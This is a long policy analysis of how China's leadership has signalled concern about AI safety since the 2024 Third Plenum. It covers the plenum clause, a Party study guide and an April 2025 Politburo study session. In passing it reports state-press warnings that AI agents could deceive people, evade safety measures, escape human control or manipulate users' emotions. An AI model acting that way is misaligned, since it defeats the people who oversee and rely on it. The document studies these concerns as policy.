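# China's Top-Level Signals on AI Safety under Xi Jinping since the 2024 Third Plenum

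## How China's leaders signal policy, and what they had said about AI before 2024

The Chinese Communist Party governs China through its own hierarchy and through a state whose ministries and legislature follow its direction. Together they are usually called the party-state. Since July 2024 its top leaders have addressed the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) several times, in a reform programme of the Party's Central Committee, in speeches by Xi Jinping, who is both the Party's general secretary and China's president, in plans and laws, and in talks with US presidents. Most of these statements are short, and the one in the reform programme is a single clause. How much a statement means depends on who issued it, the kind of document it appears in and its wording. These conventions are not secret, but an outsider can easily read too much into a speech or too little into a short clause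 in a Party decision.

### Who speaks, and which texts outrank which

The Central Committee has about 200 full members, who meet roughly once a year in a plenum, or full session, to adopt major policy documents. Tracking People's Daily, a newsletter that follows the Party's main newspaper, reported 199 full and 165 alternate members at the July 2024 plenum. The committee's members include ministers, provincial Party secretaries, senior generals and heads of state-owned companies, as Dang explained in the *South China Morning Post*. So the people who approve a plenum's decisions are largely the ones who must carry them out.

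Day-to-day power lies higher up, with the Politburo, a group of about two dozen leaders chaired by Xi. It generally meets once a month to discuss policy proposals and progress on earlier ones, according to the Takshashila Institution's *High Politics in China* (2026). About every six weeks it also holds a collective study session, where an outside expert lectures on one subject and Xi then gives a speech. Ben Murphy described this routine in a note to his translation of *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), by the state news agency Xinhua. The public sees only Xinhua's summary of the session, called the readout.

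On the state side, Premier Li Qiang heads the State Council, China's cabinet, whose ministries and agencies write most of the detailed rules. The National People's Congress (NPC) is the legislature.

Party leaders give the greatest authority to texts that they have approved collectively. *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (Wang 2025), a study for the RAND Corporation, lists three kinds: Central Committee plenum documents, five-year plans, and reports to the Party Congress, which meets every five years. These texts have this authority because of the work that goes into them. A Congress report goes through about a year of drafting and several thousand proposed revisions. Many people could have struck out any clause that survives this process, so it can carry more weight than a longer, more enthusiastic passage in a speech.

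Xi's speeches are hard to place in this ranking. They are in principle one man's words, yet they bind the officials who draft later Party documents, even when a speech gives those officials no particular task. Wang reports that under Xi, Party regulations have come to include checks that bring new Party documents into line with authoritative decisions, and Xi's speeches are now among the texts that new documents must match.

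For five-year plans, the Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council drafts the plan, and the NPC reviews and approves it. The NPC wrote this procedure into law in March 2026, as China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026) reported. China Policy's *how consequential is China's new Planning Law?* summarises the argument of Zhou Guangquan, a legislature official, that the law turns the Party's proposals into binding state will. This is a useful way to think about the whole system, in which a Party text binds the Party and someone must then convert it into state policy.

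| Text | Who issues it | Whom it binds | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision | Central Committee | Party members, and through them every ministry | Fine or license a company; it may leave open which body does the work |
| Five-year plan | State Council drafts, NPC approves | Government at all levels, and all lesser plans | Set detailed rules for a product |
| Politburo readout or speech by Xi | Xinhua publishes it | Officials, as a statement of direction | Settle the details |
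| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Companies, citizens and state bodies | Work without detailed rules, in many fields |
| Ministry rule | One or more ministries | Companies and users in a given field | Depart from law or Party policy |
| Ethical norms | Often an expert committee | Nobody, in law | Compel compliance |

The higher a document's political rank, then, the less legal force it generally has. No regulator can punish a company for breaching the plenum decision, which is at the top of the table, while ministry rules, near the bottom, oblige companies to register algorithms or label synthetic videos. The two are connected because the State Council's rule-making procedures require regulations and ministry rules to implement the Party's line, policies and decisions (Horsley 2018, *China Implements More Participatory Rulemaking Under Communist Party*).

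### From a phrase to a ministry's rule

Recommendation algorithms, the software that picks what a user sees next in a news or video feed, make a good worked case. Sheehan (2023), in *China’s AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, reconstructed the sequence:

1. In 2017 the Party turned on ByteDance, whose news apps let algorithms decide what people read. Officials saw a threat to their power to set the public agenda.
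2. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the Party's main internet regulator, worked to put such issues in front of the Central Committee.
3. In December 2020 the Central Committee published an outline on building a law-based society by 2025. In a long list of problems it asked for measures on recommendation algorithms and on deepfakes, the first time a Party policy document had done so.
4. The CAC wrote a draft rule, released it in August 2021, and in September joined eight other bodies in signing more general guidance.
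5. On 31 December 2021 the CAC and three other agencies issued the binding rule. Certain developers now had to file details of their algorithms in a state registry and complete a self-assessment.

The binding rule on algorithms came just over a year after the 2020 outline, and the rule on deepfakes, from the same outline, took nearly two years. Much of the content was added during drafting. Journalists and academics had documented how delivery apps drove couriers into dangerous work, so the final text on algorithms also protects workers whose schedules an algorithm sets. A reader of the outline could have predicted that a rule on algorithms would come, but hardly what it would contain.

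The case also had an advantage that others may lack, because an agency already wanted the rule and had the standing to write it. Where several ministries compete for a subject, or none wants it, a phrase from top leaders can go longer without being acted on. Plenum decisions leave much open about who will carry them out. The day after the July 2024 plenum, the Party group that leads the NPC's Standing Committee met to study the new decision, according to NPC Observer's *The NPC and the 2024 Third Plenum Decision* (2024). The Central Committee had named seven laws to pass or amend, none of them about AI, and set 2029 as the deadline for all its reforms. For most of the other tasks, NPC Observer found it hard to tell from the text how far the legislature would be involved, if at all.

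### Why analysts count words, and when they should not

Party leaders compress a decision into a fixed phrase, a *tifa*, which officials then repeat word for word. Wang argues that the repetition works as an instruction, because the phrase stands for an agreed policy and changing the words means changing the policy. For example, the Party gave markets a "fundamental" role in allocating resources until 2013, when the leadership made the role "decisive" and Party outlets took care to explain the difference.

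Officials show support for a phrase by repeating it, so analysts watch which officials do. In 2014 Xi began to argue that the Party should treat national security as equal to economic development, which had officially come first since 2002. The plenum of 2015 and the five-year plan that followed kept development first. The leadership settled on a common formula, an "integrated approach to development and security", only in 2020. Wang counted 40 appearances of the phrase in Chinese newspapers in 2019, 655 in 2020 and 1,594 in 2021.

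Two lessons follow for anyone reading Xi on AI. The Party's collective documents can take six years to adopt even Xi's own words, and an analyst in 2014 could not have known that this would happen. Wang calls reading such phrases an art rather than a science.

Counting a word within one document is much weaker evidence. Many foreign analysts noted that "security" appeared 91 times in the 2022 Party Congress report, up from 54 in 2017, and inferred a shift in priorities. Wang rejects this method, as did a Party newspaper in 2012. A phrase's position in a major document and its adoption by other outlets matter more. The rank of the article using it also matters. In the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, an editorial outranks a "commentator" article, and both outrank an ordinary signed piece, which may show only what one influential person thinks.

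### Safety, security and one Chinese word

The central word in Chinese texts on AI safety, *anquan* (安全), means both "safety" and "security", which makes exact wording harder to follow in English. Sheehan (2024) explains in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that a Chinese official who uses the word may be referring to catastrophic risks from advanced AI, the protection of a model against hackers, or the suppression of politically sensitive content. Where the context doesn't make the meaning clear, Sheehan writes "safety/security".

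The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either "security" or "safety", and official translators do not always choose the same one. In English, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) aims to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". Nine months later, the Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's English text of the *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (2024) listed the same four qualities as "safety, reliability, controllability and fairness". Since "secure" suggests hostile states and stolen data rather than the accidents and faulty systems suggested by "safety", someone reading only the English might think Chinese thinking had changed between the two documents, even though both Chinese texts use *anquan*.

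### What leaders had said about AI by the end of 2023

The first three of those qualities make up the leadership's standard phrase, that AI should be "safe, reliable and controllable". Xi used it in 2018, at the Politburo's first study session on AI, and senior leaders kept repeating it. Judging by the context, Sheehan thinks the phrase was mainly about national security and China's sovereign control over the technology, and much less about whether the systems themselves would behave, although to someone who works on AI safety it sounds like a call to keep machines obedient. No official definition settles the question, so this is an inference, but it fits the rules of the time. The "safety/security" evaluations that the CAC required in 2021 and 2022 targeted content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. A company could satisfy them without testing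 for loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system.

That concern entered official writing at a lower level in September 2021, when an expert committee attached to the Ministry of Science and Technology issued the "Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence". One of its six norms was a demand to "ensure that AI is always under human control", and it placed ultimate responsibility for the systems on people. By the ranking above, this was about as weak as an official text can be, because it was soft law from one ministry's advisers and there was no sign that the Politburo held the same view.

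Some of China's best-connected scientists believed that advanced AI could be catastrophic. Gao Wen, who had lectured the Politburo at the 2018 session, co-wrote a paper in 2021 on AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human abilities. He and his co-authors argued that without enough countermeasures, the default result would be catastrophic. In October 2023 the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, chair of the committee behind the 2021 norms, joined foreign co-authors in warning that unchecked AI could lead to the marginalisation or extinction of humanity. Academics fill the government's advisory bodies on AI, so these concerns could easily reach officials, though outsiders cannot trace who persuaded whom.

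On 18 October 2023, Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in a speech at the Belt and Road Forum, a gathering of China's partner governments, according to the *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). Under the initiative, research and development bodies should "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The wording is almost the same as in 2021, but this time Xi himself announced the initiative containing it, and Sheehan takes this as the point at which the top leadership endorsed the principle.

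The line is only one item in the fifth of eleven suggestions to all countries, alongside others on explainable systems and accurate data. Several of the eleven deal with China's grievances and diplomatic aims, including respect for national sovereignty, opposition to "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI, and a larger voice for developing countries. The Initiative binds no government. In his *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023), the UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, asked for it to be circulated as a General Assembly document, which gave it an audience but did not make it binding. Within about two weeks, a CAC official, Gao Lin, proposed at a meeting of China's cybersecurity standards committee that the Initiative serve as a guiding framework for new standards, according to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting.

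In November a vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where China signed the Bletchley Declaration with twenty-eight other parties, including the United States and the European Union. The declaration addressed risks from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at the time, and the need to cooperate against them. China had not endorsed those concerns so plainly before. But the declaration placed no new requirements on its signatories, and Beijing had another motive that would have been enough by itself, since Chinese officials had often complained that others might shut them out of international rule-making on AI. Sheehan concluded that the signature could not show whether the leadership was worried about the risks or wanted to keep a say in the rules.

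Both texts were aimed at an international audience. The nearest domestic equivalent from the top leadership was probably an opinion on ethics in science, issued by the Central Committee and the State Council in March 2022. It named AI, the life sciences and medicine as the three areas of particular concern, and dealt mainly with the ethical safeguards that scientists and developers should set up for themselves.

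## The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety and how the Party explained it

Until 2024, Chinese leaders had made their plainest statements about AI safety to foreigners. That July they included the subject in a domestic document of the highest rank, the Decision of the Central Committee's Third Plenum, which was held from 15 to 18 July. The Central Committee published the Decision on 21 July. Third plenums usually deal with economic reform, according to the China Studies Centre's *Third Plenum of the 20th Central Committee*, and the best known, in 1978, began the opening of China's economy. The part of the 2024 Decision on AI safety is twelve Chinese characters long. ChinaTalk's *Tech Policy at the Third Plenum* puts the whole Decision at 50 pages and 300 reform measures, with another 21 pages of explanation by Xi.

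### The wording and its translations

The clause reads 建立人工智能安全监管制度. The Party's official English version is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan's August 2024 article on Chinese views of AI safety gives a translation closer to the original, "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

The last word of the Chinese clause, *zhidu*, means a system in the sense of standing rules and arrangements, which could include an agency but need not. Chinese nouns do not mark the plural, so the "systems" in the official English translation may be a single system. The Chinese also has no word corresponding to "ensure".

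*Jianguan*, the word translated as "oversight", is the ordinary term for what financial regulators do. In the bilingual passages that NPC Observer reproduced from the same Decision, the official translation renders it as "oversight" for private companies and "regulation" for finance. "Oversight" of AI therefore doesn't imply something gentler than regulation.

*Anquan* is harder to translate because it can mean either "safety" or "security". BNN Bloomberg's *Highlights of China CPC Third Plenum's Resolution on Reforms* (2024), a list from the day the resolution was published, has "AI security supervision system". Interpret: China's *100 Questions for Study and Guidance on the Resolution*, a partial translation of a Party study guide, switches from "AI safety" to "AI security" within two lines, although the Chinese term stays the same. Zhang and Li (2025), two scholars at the Chinese Academy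 of Social Sciences, also chose "security" for the English title of their paper, *Establishing an Artificial Intelligence Security Regulator System in China*.

The Party's own translators chose "safety". Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI risk, noted in its 2025 review *AI Safety in China* that translations of some earlier documents had used "security" instead. In a text this important, the change may well have been deliberate, but it is evidence of how Beijing wanted foreigners to read the clause. Chinese officials work from the Chinese, so the surrounding text mattered more to them.

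### Next to biosafety and disaster relief

The clause appears in the Decision's part on national security, in a subsection on public security governance. The subsection begins with emergency response and "disaster prevention, mitigation, and relief", then covers workplace accidents, food and drug safety, and biosafety, where the task is monitoring, early warning and risk control. It ends with cybersecurity, followed by AI safety.

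Because the clause appeared alongside these items, Sheehan inferred that the drafters had in mind large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial disasters or epidemics. In September he told Colville (2024), in *How China Thinks About AI Safety*, that no document at this level had referred so directly to AI safety as a matter of public safety. He said Party leaders had previously used *anquan* in relation to AI mostly to mean political stability and content control. He also noticed that some of the explanatory material used terms that officials had earlier applied to large industrial accidents.

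The drafters' choice of verb also suggests that the leadership did not regard China's existing AI rules as a system for supervising AI safety. For the other items in the subsection, the drafters wrote of improving, refining or strengthening existing arrangements. They used *jianli*, "establish", only for AI. In July 2024 China already had binding rules on recommendation algorithms, on deepfakes and, since August 2023, on services offered to the public that use generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or video. NPC Observer reports that Xi had told the drafters to leave out measures that the leadership had already ordered and officials were already carrying out. That instruction supports the same reading, although NPC Observer found that the drafters did not always follow it in the passages on the legislature.

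A separate clause on generative AI appears in the Decision's section on culture, among measures for managing the internet. China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's language and media, translated the clause.

| | Clause on generative AI | Clause on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese text | 完善生成式人工智能发展和管理机制 | 建立人工智能安全监管制度 |
| English | "improve the development and management mechanism of generative artificial intelligence" | "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence" |
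| Part of the Decision | Culture, under internet governance | National security, under public security governance |
| Starting point | Rules in force since 2023 | Nothing the drafters counted as a system |
| Likely concern | What AI-generated content does to public opinion | Large-scale threats to public safety |

China Media Project linked the safety clause to the one on generative AI, presenting the supervision system as a step towards better management of the technology. Some early readers concluded that Beijing still saw AI governance chiefly as control of content. The document's layout is evidence against this reading. If the drafters had wanted the safety system to police what chatbots write, they could have put it in the part on culture, where they had just mentioned generative AI. Sheehan said "with confidence" that the safety clause was not about AI-generated content.

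The clause's position next to cybersecurity is more ambiguous, since it could support a narrower reading in which *anquan* means protecting models and their data from attack. Ten days after the Decision came out, Wu Shizhong, an academician who once headed the state secrets administration, gave a talk on AI *anquan*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17* reports that he wanted researchers to study the safety of the models themselves, their security against attackers, and ethics. Even for someone with his background in state secrets, the term evidently covered all three, and the Decision does not require officials to choose between them.

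### What the clause leaves open

The clause names no agency and no risks. It gives nobody the power to test, license or halt an AI system, and it does not specify whether supervision should cover every chatbot and driverless car or only the few most capable models.

The Decision is more specific about finance than about AI safety. It promises a Finance Law, brings all financial activities under regulation, and calls for rules to hold regulators accountable and for better coordination between central and local authorities. An official reading that passage would know what kind of statute to expect and how broadly it should apply. By comparison, the AI clause suggests that the leadership had agreed that a system was needed but had not yet agreed, or tried to agree, on its design.

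The only deadline that applies is the Decision's general one of 2029, which is a long way off in AI. When the plenum met, ChatGPT, which had set off the wave of generative AI, had been out for less than two years.

The legislature's officials did not fill the gap either. At a press conference after the plenum, Shen Chunyao, director of the legislature's Legislative Affairs Commission, described how the Decision as a whole could become law. The legislature could pass a new statute where reform needed one, or authorise trials first where experience was lacking. It could also amend existing laws, one at a time or in packages, or adopt a short decision at once and write the full law later. AI safety supervision could be introduced by any of these routes, or equally by a ministry's rule without the legislature's involvement.

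In January 2025, Concordia AI was certain that the party-state would implement the clause, given the document's authority, but did not know what steps it would take, or whether they would mean a national AI law or new institutions. Months later, when it had a more detailed text for comparison, Concordia AI listed the Third Plenum's reference among the "more vague statements" on the subject in *AI Safety in China #20*.

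### Question 97

Party publishers issue study materials to help members understand plenum decisions. The materials for the Third Plenum included the *100 Questions*, compiled by teams at two publishing houses. The Party's Propaganda Department runs one, and the other belongs to its Organization Department, which manages officials' appointments. The book has no legal force, but it is the sort of text a county official would use to learn what the leadership expects.

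Question 97 is why China must establish a supervision system for AI safety. The answer is very probably the "official explainer" that Sheehan summarised in August 2024, since both have the same list of risks. The answer gives three reasons for the system: AI is developing fast, China needs it for high-quality growth, and China wants to help lead global AI governance.

The guide links AI's dangers to the speed of its development. AI may change the structure of employment, strain the law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Through these it may affect government, economic security, social stability and global governance. The guide does not mention weapons, sabotage or loss of control, which readers might have expected because the Decision places AI beside biosafety and disaster relief.

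The compilers also reused old material. Their list of dangers and the call for "forward-looking prevention" that follows it match a paragraph in the State Council's 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan almost word for word. The words they credit to Xi, about assessing potential risks and keeping AI safe, reliable and controllable, come from his 2018 study session. They added that large models and generative AI had made a breakthrough, but described the dangers of 2024 in sentences written five years before ChatGPT. This limits what the omission of loss of control can prove about the leadership's thinking. The leadership may not have been considering it, or a team at a publishing house, with a hundred or so questions to answer quickly, may have reused a paragraph that the State Council had already approved.

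Another passage in the same book suggests that AI was a recent addition to security doctrine. Question 97 describes AI security as an important part of Xi's Overall National Security Outlook, a doctrine that extends national security well beyond armies and borders. Question 95 lists sixteen fields that national security covers, including the deep sea and the polar regions but not AI. The list is open-ended, so it does not rule AI out.

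The part on global governance concerns China's standing among other powers. It notes that the United States has set AI safety standards, the European Union has written regulations and Britain has held a summit. It cites Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative, calls for China to offer the world its own solutions, and condemns the "small yard, high fence", an American phrase for tight controls on a few chosen technologies. Part of the case for supervising AI at home, then, is that China should have its own rules if it hopes to shape the world's.

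### The line about "uninhibited growth"

The guide's most widely quoted sentence abroad comes from the passage on growth. It reached English readers in August 2024 through an article in *The Economist* headed "Is Xi Jinping an AI doomer?", which quoted a Party study guide's call for China to "abandon uninhibited growth that comes at the cost of sacrificing safety".

Question 97 contains a phrase that fits, 摒弃以牺牲安全为代价的粗放增长. Interpret: China translates it as "abandon the pursuit of extensive growth at the expense of safety". The two translations differ on *cufang*, a stock term in Chinese economics for growth that comes from using more land, labour and capital, with little care for efficiency or the damage done. The term would make a Chinese official think of steel mills, while "uninhibited growth" in an article about AI suggests technology advancing beyond its makers' control.

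A reader who saw the line only as a quotation could reasonably suspect that it had nothing to do with AI, because the *100 Questions* covers everything from the social credit system to military command, and a remark about crude growth would fit on many of its pages. Question 17, for instance, describes the whole economy as moving away from growth through ever larger inputs.

The rest of the sentence shows that the line about growth does concern AI. The sentence begins with the use of AI to promote high-quality development, then turns to the lessons of "development first, governance later" in human history and the unpredictable risks of "a disruptive technology such as AI". The line about growth comes next, followed immediately by the remedy, which is to strengthen AI safety regulation so that China can develop and govern at the same time.

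The remark is narrower than the English made it seem, however. It rejects building up an industry by letting companies spread a technology through the economy and having the state deal with the harm later. It does not propose slower research or a limit on what models can do, and the sentence before it calls AI an important engine of high-quality development. The answer's practical advice is to examine every "disruptive innovation" for loopholes and blind spots and to deal with these promptly. This is the closest the answer comes to describing a supervisor's daily work.

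### What the guide can show about Xi

*The Economist* saw the Decision's listing of AI beside biohazards and natural disasters, and the study guide's language, as signs that Xi himself took warnings of catastrophe seriously.

The link to Xi depends partly on who edited the guide. In a talk recorded as *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI said that Xi and other members of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Politburo's small top group, co-edited the official study materials. But Interpret: China credits the *100 Questions* only to teams at the two publishers, so Xi's editorial credit may belong to a companion volume. Even if he is credited on the guide, a shared credit for a long book would not show which leader chose a given sentence, or whether any of them read it.

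Sceptics replied that all this was stock Party language. They argued that Party documents mix signals of what the leadership is thinking about with phrases kept for continuity with older texts and truisms that officials can cite later as proof that they had thought of a danger, and that outsiders easily mistake the padding for signals. Such a sceptic would not expect strong action on AI merely because it appears in the same paragraph as biosafety, and would read the line about growth as Xi's usual theme of balancing the economy against security. They would also assume that by a "safe" model the Party means above all one that gives politically correct answers.

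The texts contradict parts of this reply. The line about growth is about AI, and a separate clause elsewhere in the Decision covers political content. The charge of padding is much harder to dismiss, because so much of the guide's account of risk dates from 2017 and 2018.

The guide's most striking phrase, which *The Economist* quoted as "the fate of all mankind", adapts earlier official language. The *全球人工智能治理倡议* of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Chinese text of the 2023 Initiative, says that the governance of AI bears on the fate of all humanity. The guide drops the word "governance", so that AI itself bears on that fate, and uses the phrase to open its passage on diplomacy. The omission of one word is a poor basis for conclusions about what worries Xi, even if the phrase sounds like someone's considered fear.

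The scientists the leadership listened to also disagreed with each other. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai, a few weeks before the Decision appeared, Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the head of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Lab, argued that research urgently needed to shift towards safety. Gao Wen, who lectured the Politburo in 2018, described human-level general AI as a distant possibility. When Colville asked what the Party's top leaders understood about AI, Sheehan replied, "we don't really know". He mentioned a letter in which Xi congratulated Yao on twenty years of work in China, but called such evidence circumstantial.

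Still, the sceptics' argument applies better to the guide than to the Decision. The guide repeats old phrases, but the clause it explains was new and came from the Central Committee. That supports the claim that the leadership collectively decided China lacked a system for supervising AI safety and should have one. These texts don't contain the evidence needed to support *The Economist*'s claim about Xi's own beliefs.

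### Other voices, other risks

In the weeks after the plenum, others explained what the Decision meant for AI, each focusing mainly on the concerns of their own profession.

An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, parts of which Sheehan translated, came closest to the fears of AI safety researchers. It focused on the potential dangers of large models and called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for advanced techniques to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. A foreign specialist would recognise this as AI safety in the usual sense, which cannot be said of the study guide. However, the article did not carry the paper's full authority because it was not an editorial.

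Such ideas were already appearing in the state press. On 17 July, while the Central Committee was still in session, Xinhua published an article about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help. It described the risk that agents might deceive people, get round safety measures and escape human control, and it drew on the 2023 paper Yao wrote with foreign colleagues. In November the *People's Daily* gave a page to three expert essays on AI oversight. One discussed agents that interact unpredictably, as in a stock-market "flash crash", or manipulate their users' emotions. Concordia AI, which recorded both items, did not trace either to an instruction from higher authorities.

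Zhuang Rongwen, head of the internet regulator, the CAC, had more power to put the clause into practice. On 12 August he gave Xinhua an interview on what the Decision meant for governing cyberspace. He spoke first of strengthening China's own large models and computing power and of guiding the use of AI across industries. He then promised to hold a safety/security "bottom line" through standards for safety testing and emergency response. He wanted to prevent three kinds of misuse: leaks of personal information, fabricated information and breaches of intellectual property.

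Zhuang's agency, the CAC, already policed all of these. He was also upbeat about the industry. Xinhua's *China sees dynamic generative AI services with 190 models in use* (2024) cites him as reporting more than 190 registered generative AI services with over 600 million registered users. Only the reference to emergency response recalls the part of the Decision that contains the safety clause. If the CAC were given the job, Zhuang's interview suggests that "AI safety supervision" could look much like the supervision the agency already carried out.

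Beijing's city government acted even sooner, issuing a two-year plan on 26 July to spread AI through the city's economy. One paragraph of the plan covers safety and calls for testing standards, tests of ethical alignment, and a system for assessing and warning of risks. City officials had probably drafted most of this before the Decision appeared, so it is weak evidence that they were responding to the Decision.

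In January 2025, half a year after the Decision, Zhang and Li, two scholars at a leading state academy, were still proposing the outlines of a supervision system. They wrote for other scholars, in a journal section devoted to studying the plenum's spirit. They recommended the system both as a necessary answer to the risks of AI and as a first step toward releasing new sources of economic growth. They wanted "responsible" regulation in which the government leads and the market and social groups take part.

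### The signs that Sheehan said to watch for

At the end of August 2024, Sheehan found the evidence mixed. He believed that China's leaders saw AI safety as a matter of large threats to the public and intended to act. He could not tell which threats they meant or which tools they would use, and he thought only the government's later actions would make this clear.

He expected work on safety to grow alongside work on capability, not to displace the race to catch up with the United States. He noted that Chinese policy advisers like to repeat a Party saying that failing to develop is the greatest threat to security.

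One sign to look for was official backing for the laboratories, some of them state-linked, that test models for dangerous abilities. Regulators could require companies to show that their models passed such tests. A stronger sign would be a national body like the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States founded in 2023. Rumours circulated throughout 2024 that prominent figures in Chinese AI were pressing for one and that the government was considering it. But several state bodies wanted to lead on AI governance, and many of them would have to agree to a new institution. Sheehan expected the mission, leadership and powers of any such body to reveal what the government cared about.

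These are good tests because passing them requires sacrifice. Officials give up nothing by repeating a phrase about safety, but mandatory testing burdens companies that the state wants to succeed, and a new institution takes authority from existing ones.

By January 2025 there had been a little progress on each. Concordia AI had collected over 40 Chinese safety evaluations and knew of at least three government-backed research institutions that had published tests for frontier AI. The city governments of Shanghai and Beijing had each founded an AI safety body. Shanghai founded its body on 8 July 2024, before the plenum, and Concordia AI had found no news of its activities since. Beijing's opened in September under Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who specialises in AI ethics and safety. At national level, the CAC's standards committee had published an AI Safety Governance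 Framework, officially to carry out the 2023 Initiative. In 2025 China gained a counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). The Carnegie Endowment (2025) assessed its prospects.

The binding rules had changed least. Anyone offering a chatbot or image generator to the Chinese public had to register it, let regulators examine the model before release and put it through test questions on political content, discrimination and commercial violations. Developers registered 238 systems in 2024, bringing the total since 2023 to 302. Officials could already delay a model's release until it passed these tests, but six months after the plenum they were still not required to test for the large-scale dangers that Sheehan had read into the clause.

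## The Politburo study session on AI of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, the Politburo held a collective study session on "strengthening the development and supervision" of AI. The Third Plenum had used the same Chinese term for supervision, *jianguan*, in its clause on AI safety nine months earlier. The Politburo had held only one previous study session on AI, in October 2018, four years before ChatGPT was released.

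A study session is a seminar and adopts no document, but leaders use it for more than learning. DigiChina, a project on Chinese technology policy now based at Stanford University, published an English version of the 2018 readout, *Translation* (2018). The introduction cites the scholar Yiyi Lu, who wrote that the sessions also send signals to lower officials, build agreement among the leaders, advance policies and improve the leaders' image.

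The signal from the April 2025 session reached lower levels of the Party within weeks. In its Party study guide for May, Beijing Institute of Technology (2025) listed the session's readout third among twelve compulsory texts for all staff and students. One of the three optional articles, by Gao Wen, who lectured at the Politburo's 2018 study session on AI, was about seizing AI's "historic opportunity". None of the three had safety or regulation in its title.

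### The lecturer and the missing lecture

The readout that Xinhua published on 26 April is the only public record of the session. The lecture, the lecturer's policy recommendations, the Politburo's discussion and the full text of Xi's speech remain private, so leaders may have discussed things that the readout doesn't mention.

The lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University and its president from 2003 to 2014. His fields are computer vision, pattern recognition and computing architectures. Concordia AI noted that he had rarely spoken in public about large models. *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study*, from the newsletter Geopolitechs, adds that in 1986 he co-founded what it calls China's first research institute dedicated to AI, and that he later started a national competition for driverless vehicles. He was a delegate to three Party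 Congresses.

Concordia AI took the choice of Zheng as a sign that the leaders were interested in AI broadly, not only in the most capable general-purpose models. That seems reasonable, but a lecturer's specialism is a poor guide to what he says in private. Nothing in the readout of the 2018 session suggested that its lecturer, Gao Wen, would co-write a warning about catastrophic AI three years later.

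### What most of the readout is about

Xinhua's Chinese headline covers self-reliance, a focus on applications, and the "healthy and orderly" development of AI, but not supervision, which was half of the session's formal subject. The official English version, in China Daily's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025), leaves out the formal subject altogether, so foreign readers would not learn from it that the Politburo had met to discuss supervision as well as development.

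The readout covers Xi's speech in six paragraphs, about 750 Chinese characters in all. The fifth paragraph, on risk, is the shortest, at roughly 100 characters.

In the first paragraph, Xi calls AI a strategic technology, credits the Central Committee with a leap in China's abilities, and admits to "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies (translation by Interpret: China). The admission explains his next instruction, which is to face up to the gaps and work harder. The other widely used translation of the Xinhua text, by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, lacks the sentence containing the admission, so its readers had to guess which gaps Xi meant.

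In the second paragraph Xi turns to basic research and the technologies that China has trouble buying or making, above all high-end chips and foundational software. He wants a hardware and software system that is *zizhu kekong*, "independent and controllable". In the third paragraph he lists China's advantages: plentiful data, a complete range of industries, many places to use AI and a huge market. He tells officials to build computing infrastructure and to let companies lead the joint work of industry, universities and research institutes. Geopolitechs called this the first time the top leadership had explicitly endorsed such a role for companies, after long reliance on universities and state institutes.

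In the fourth paragraph, Xi calls for supporting AI through intellectual property rules, taxes, finance, government purchasing and access to public facilities. He also wants AI taught at every stage of schooling and better career support for researchers. The sixth paragraph, after the one on risk, covers international cooperation, technical help for the Global South and a global framework of rules and standards.

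Xi mentions supervision once outside the paragraph on risk. At the end of the first paragraph, he lists improving the "structural mechanism" for AI supervision (CSET's translation) among the general tasks. He uses the verb *wanshan* (to improve or perfect), whereas the plenum used *jianli* (to establish), so by April 2025 the leadership was talking as if some arrangements already existed. However, the plenum referred to AI *safety* supervision, while Xi referred to AI supervision in general, which would include the rules on chatbots and algorithms that officials were already enforcing.

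### The paragraph on risk

The first of the paragraph's two sentences states that AI brings unprecedented opportunities for development and unprecedented risks and challenges, but it contains no instructions and names no specific risk. The Chinese uses slightly different words for the opportunities, *qiansuo weiyou* ("never before had"), and the risks, *qiansuo weiyu* ("never before met"). Translators use "unprecedented" for both.

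The second sentence contains the instructions. Officials must understand how AI is developing, speed up work on rules, and build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, to ensure that AI is safe, reliable and controllable. A superior could hardly check whether officials understand a trend, and "safe, reliable and controllable" describes a result, so the remaining tasks are writing rules and building the three systems.

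The rules Xi lists are laws and regulations, policies, standards for applications, and ethical guidelines. They range from laws that can bind companies to ethical guidelines that bind nobody. He doesn't say which is most urgent, and he refers only to "relevant" laws, without promising a single national AI law. A ministry could therefore claim to be following the instruction by issuing a few more ethical guidelines.

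The three systems are more specific, and nothing like them appeared in the two earlier leadership texts on AI, the 2018 readout and the plenum's clause. They form a sequence of monitoring the technology for signs of trouble, issuing warnings, and responding to them. But the readout does not specify what officials should monitor, what level of danger should trigger a warning, or which agency should respond. Its wording could cover tracking deepfake fraud or detecting that a model had begun to evade its operators. Xi did not ask for limits on the training of powerful models or for tests that they must pass before release.

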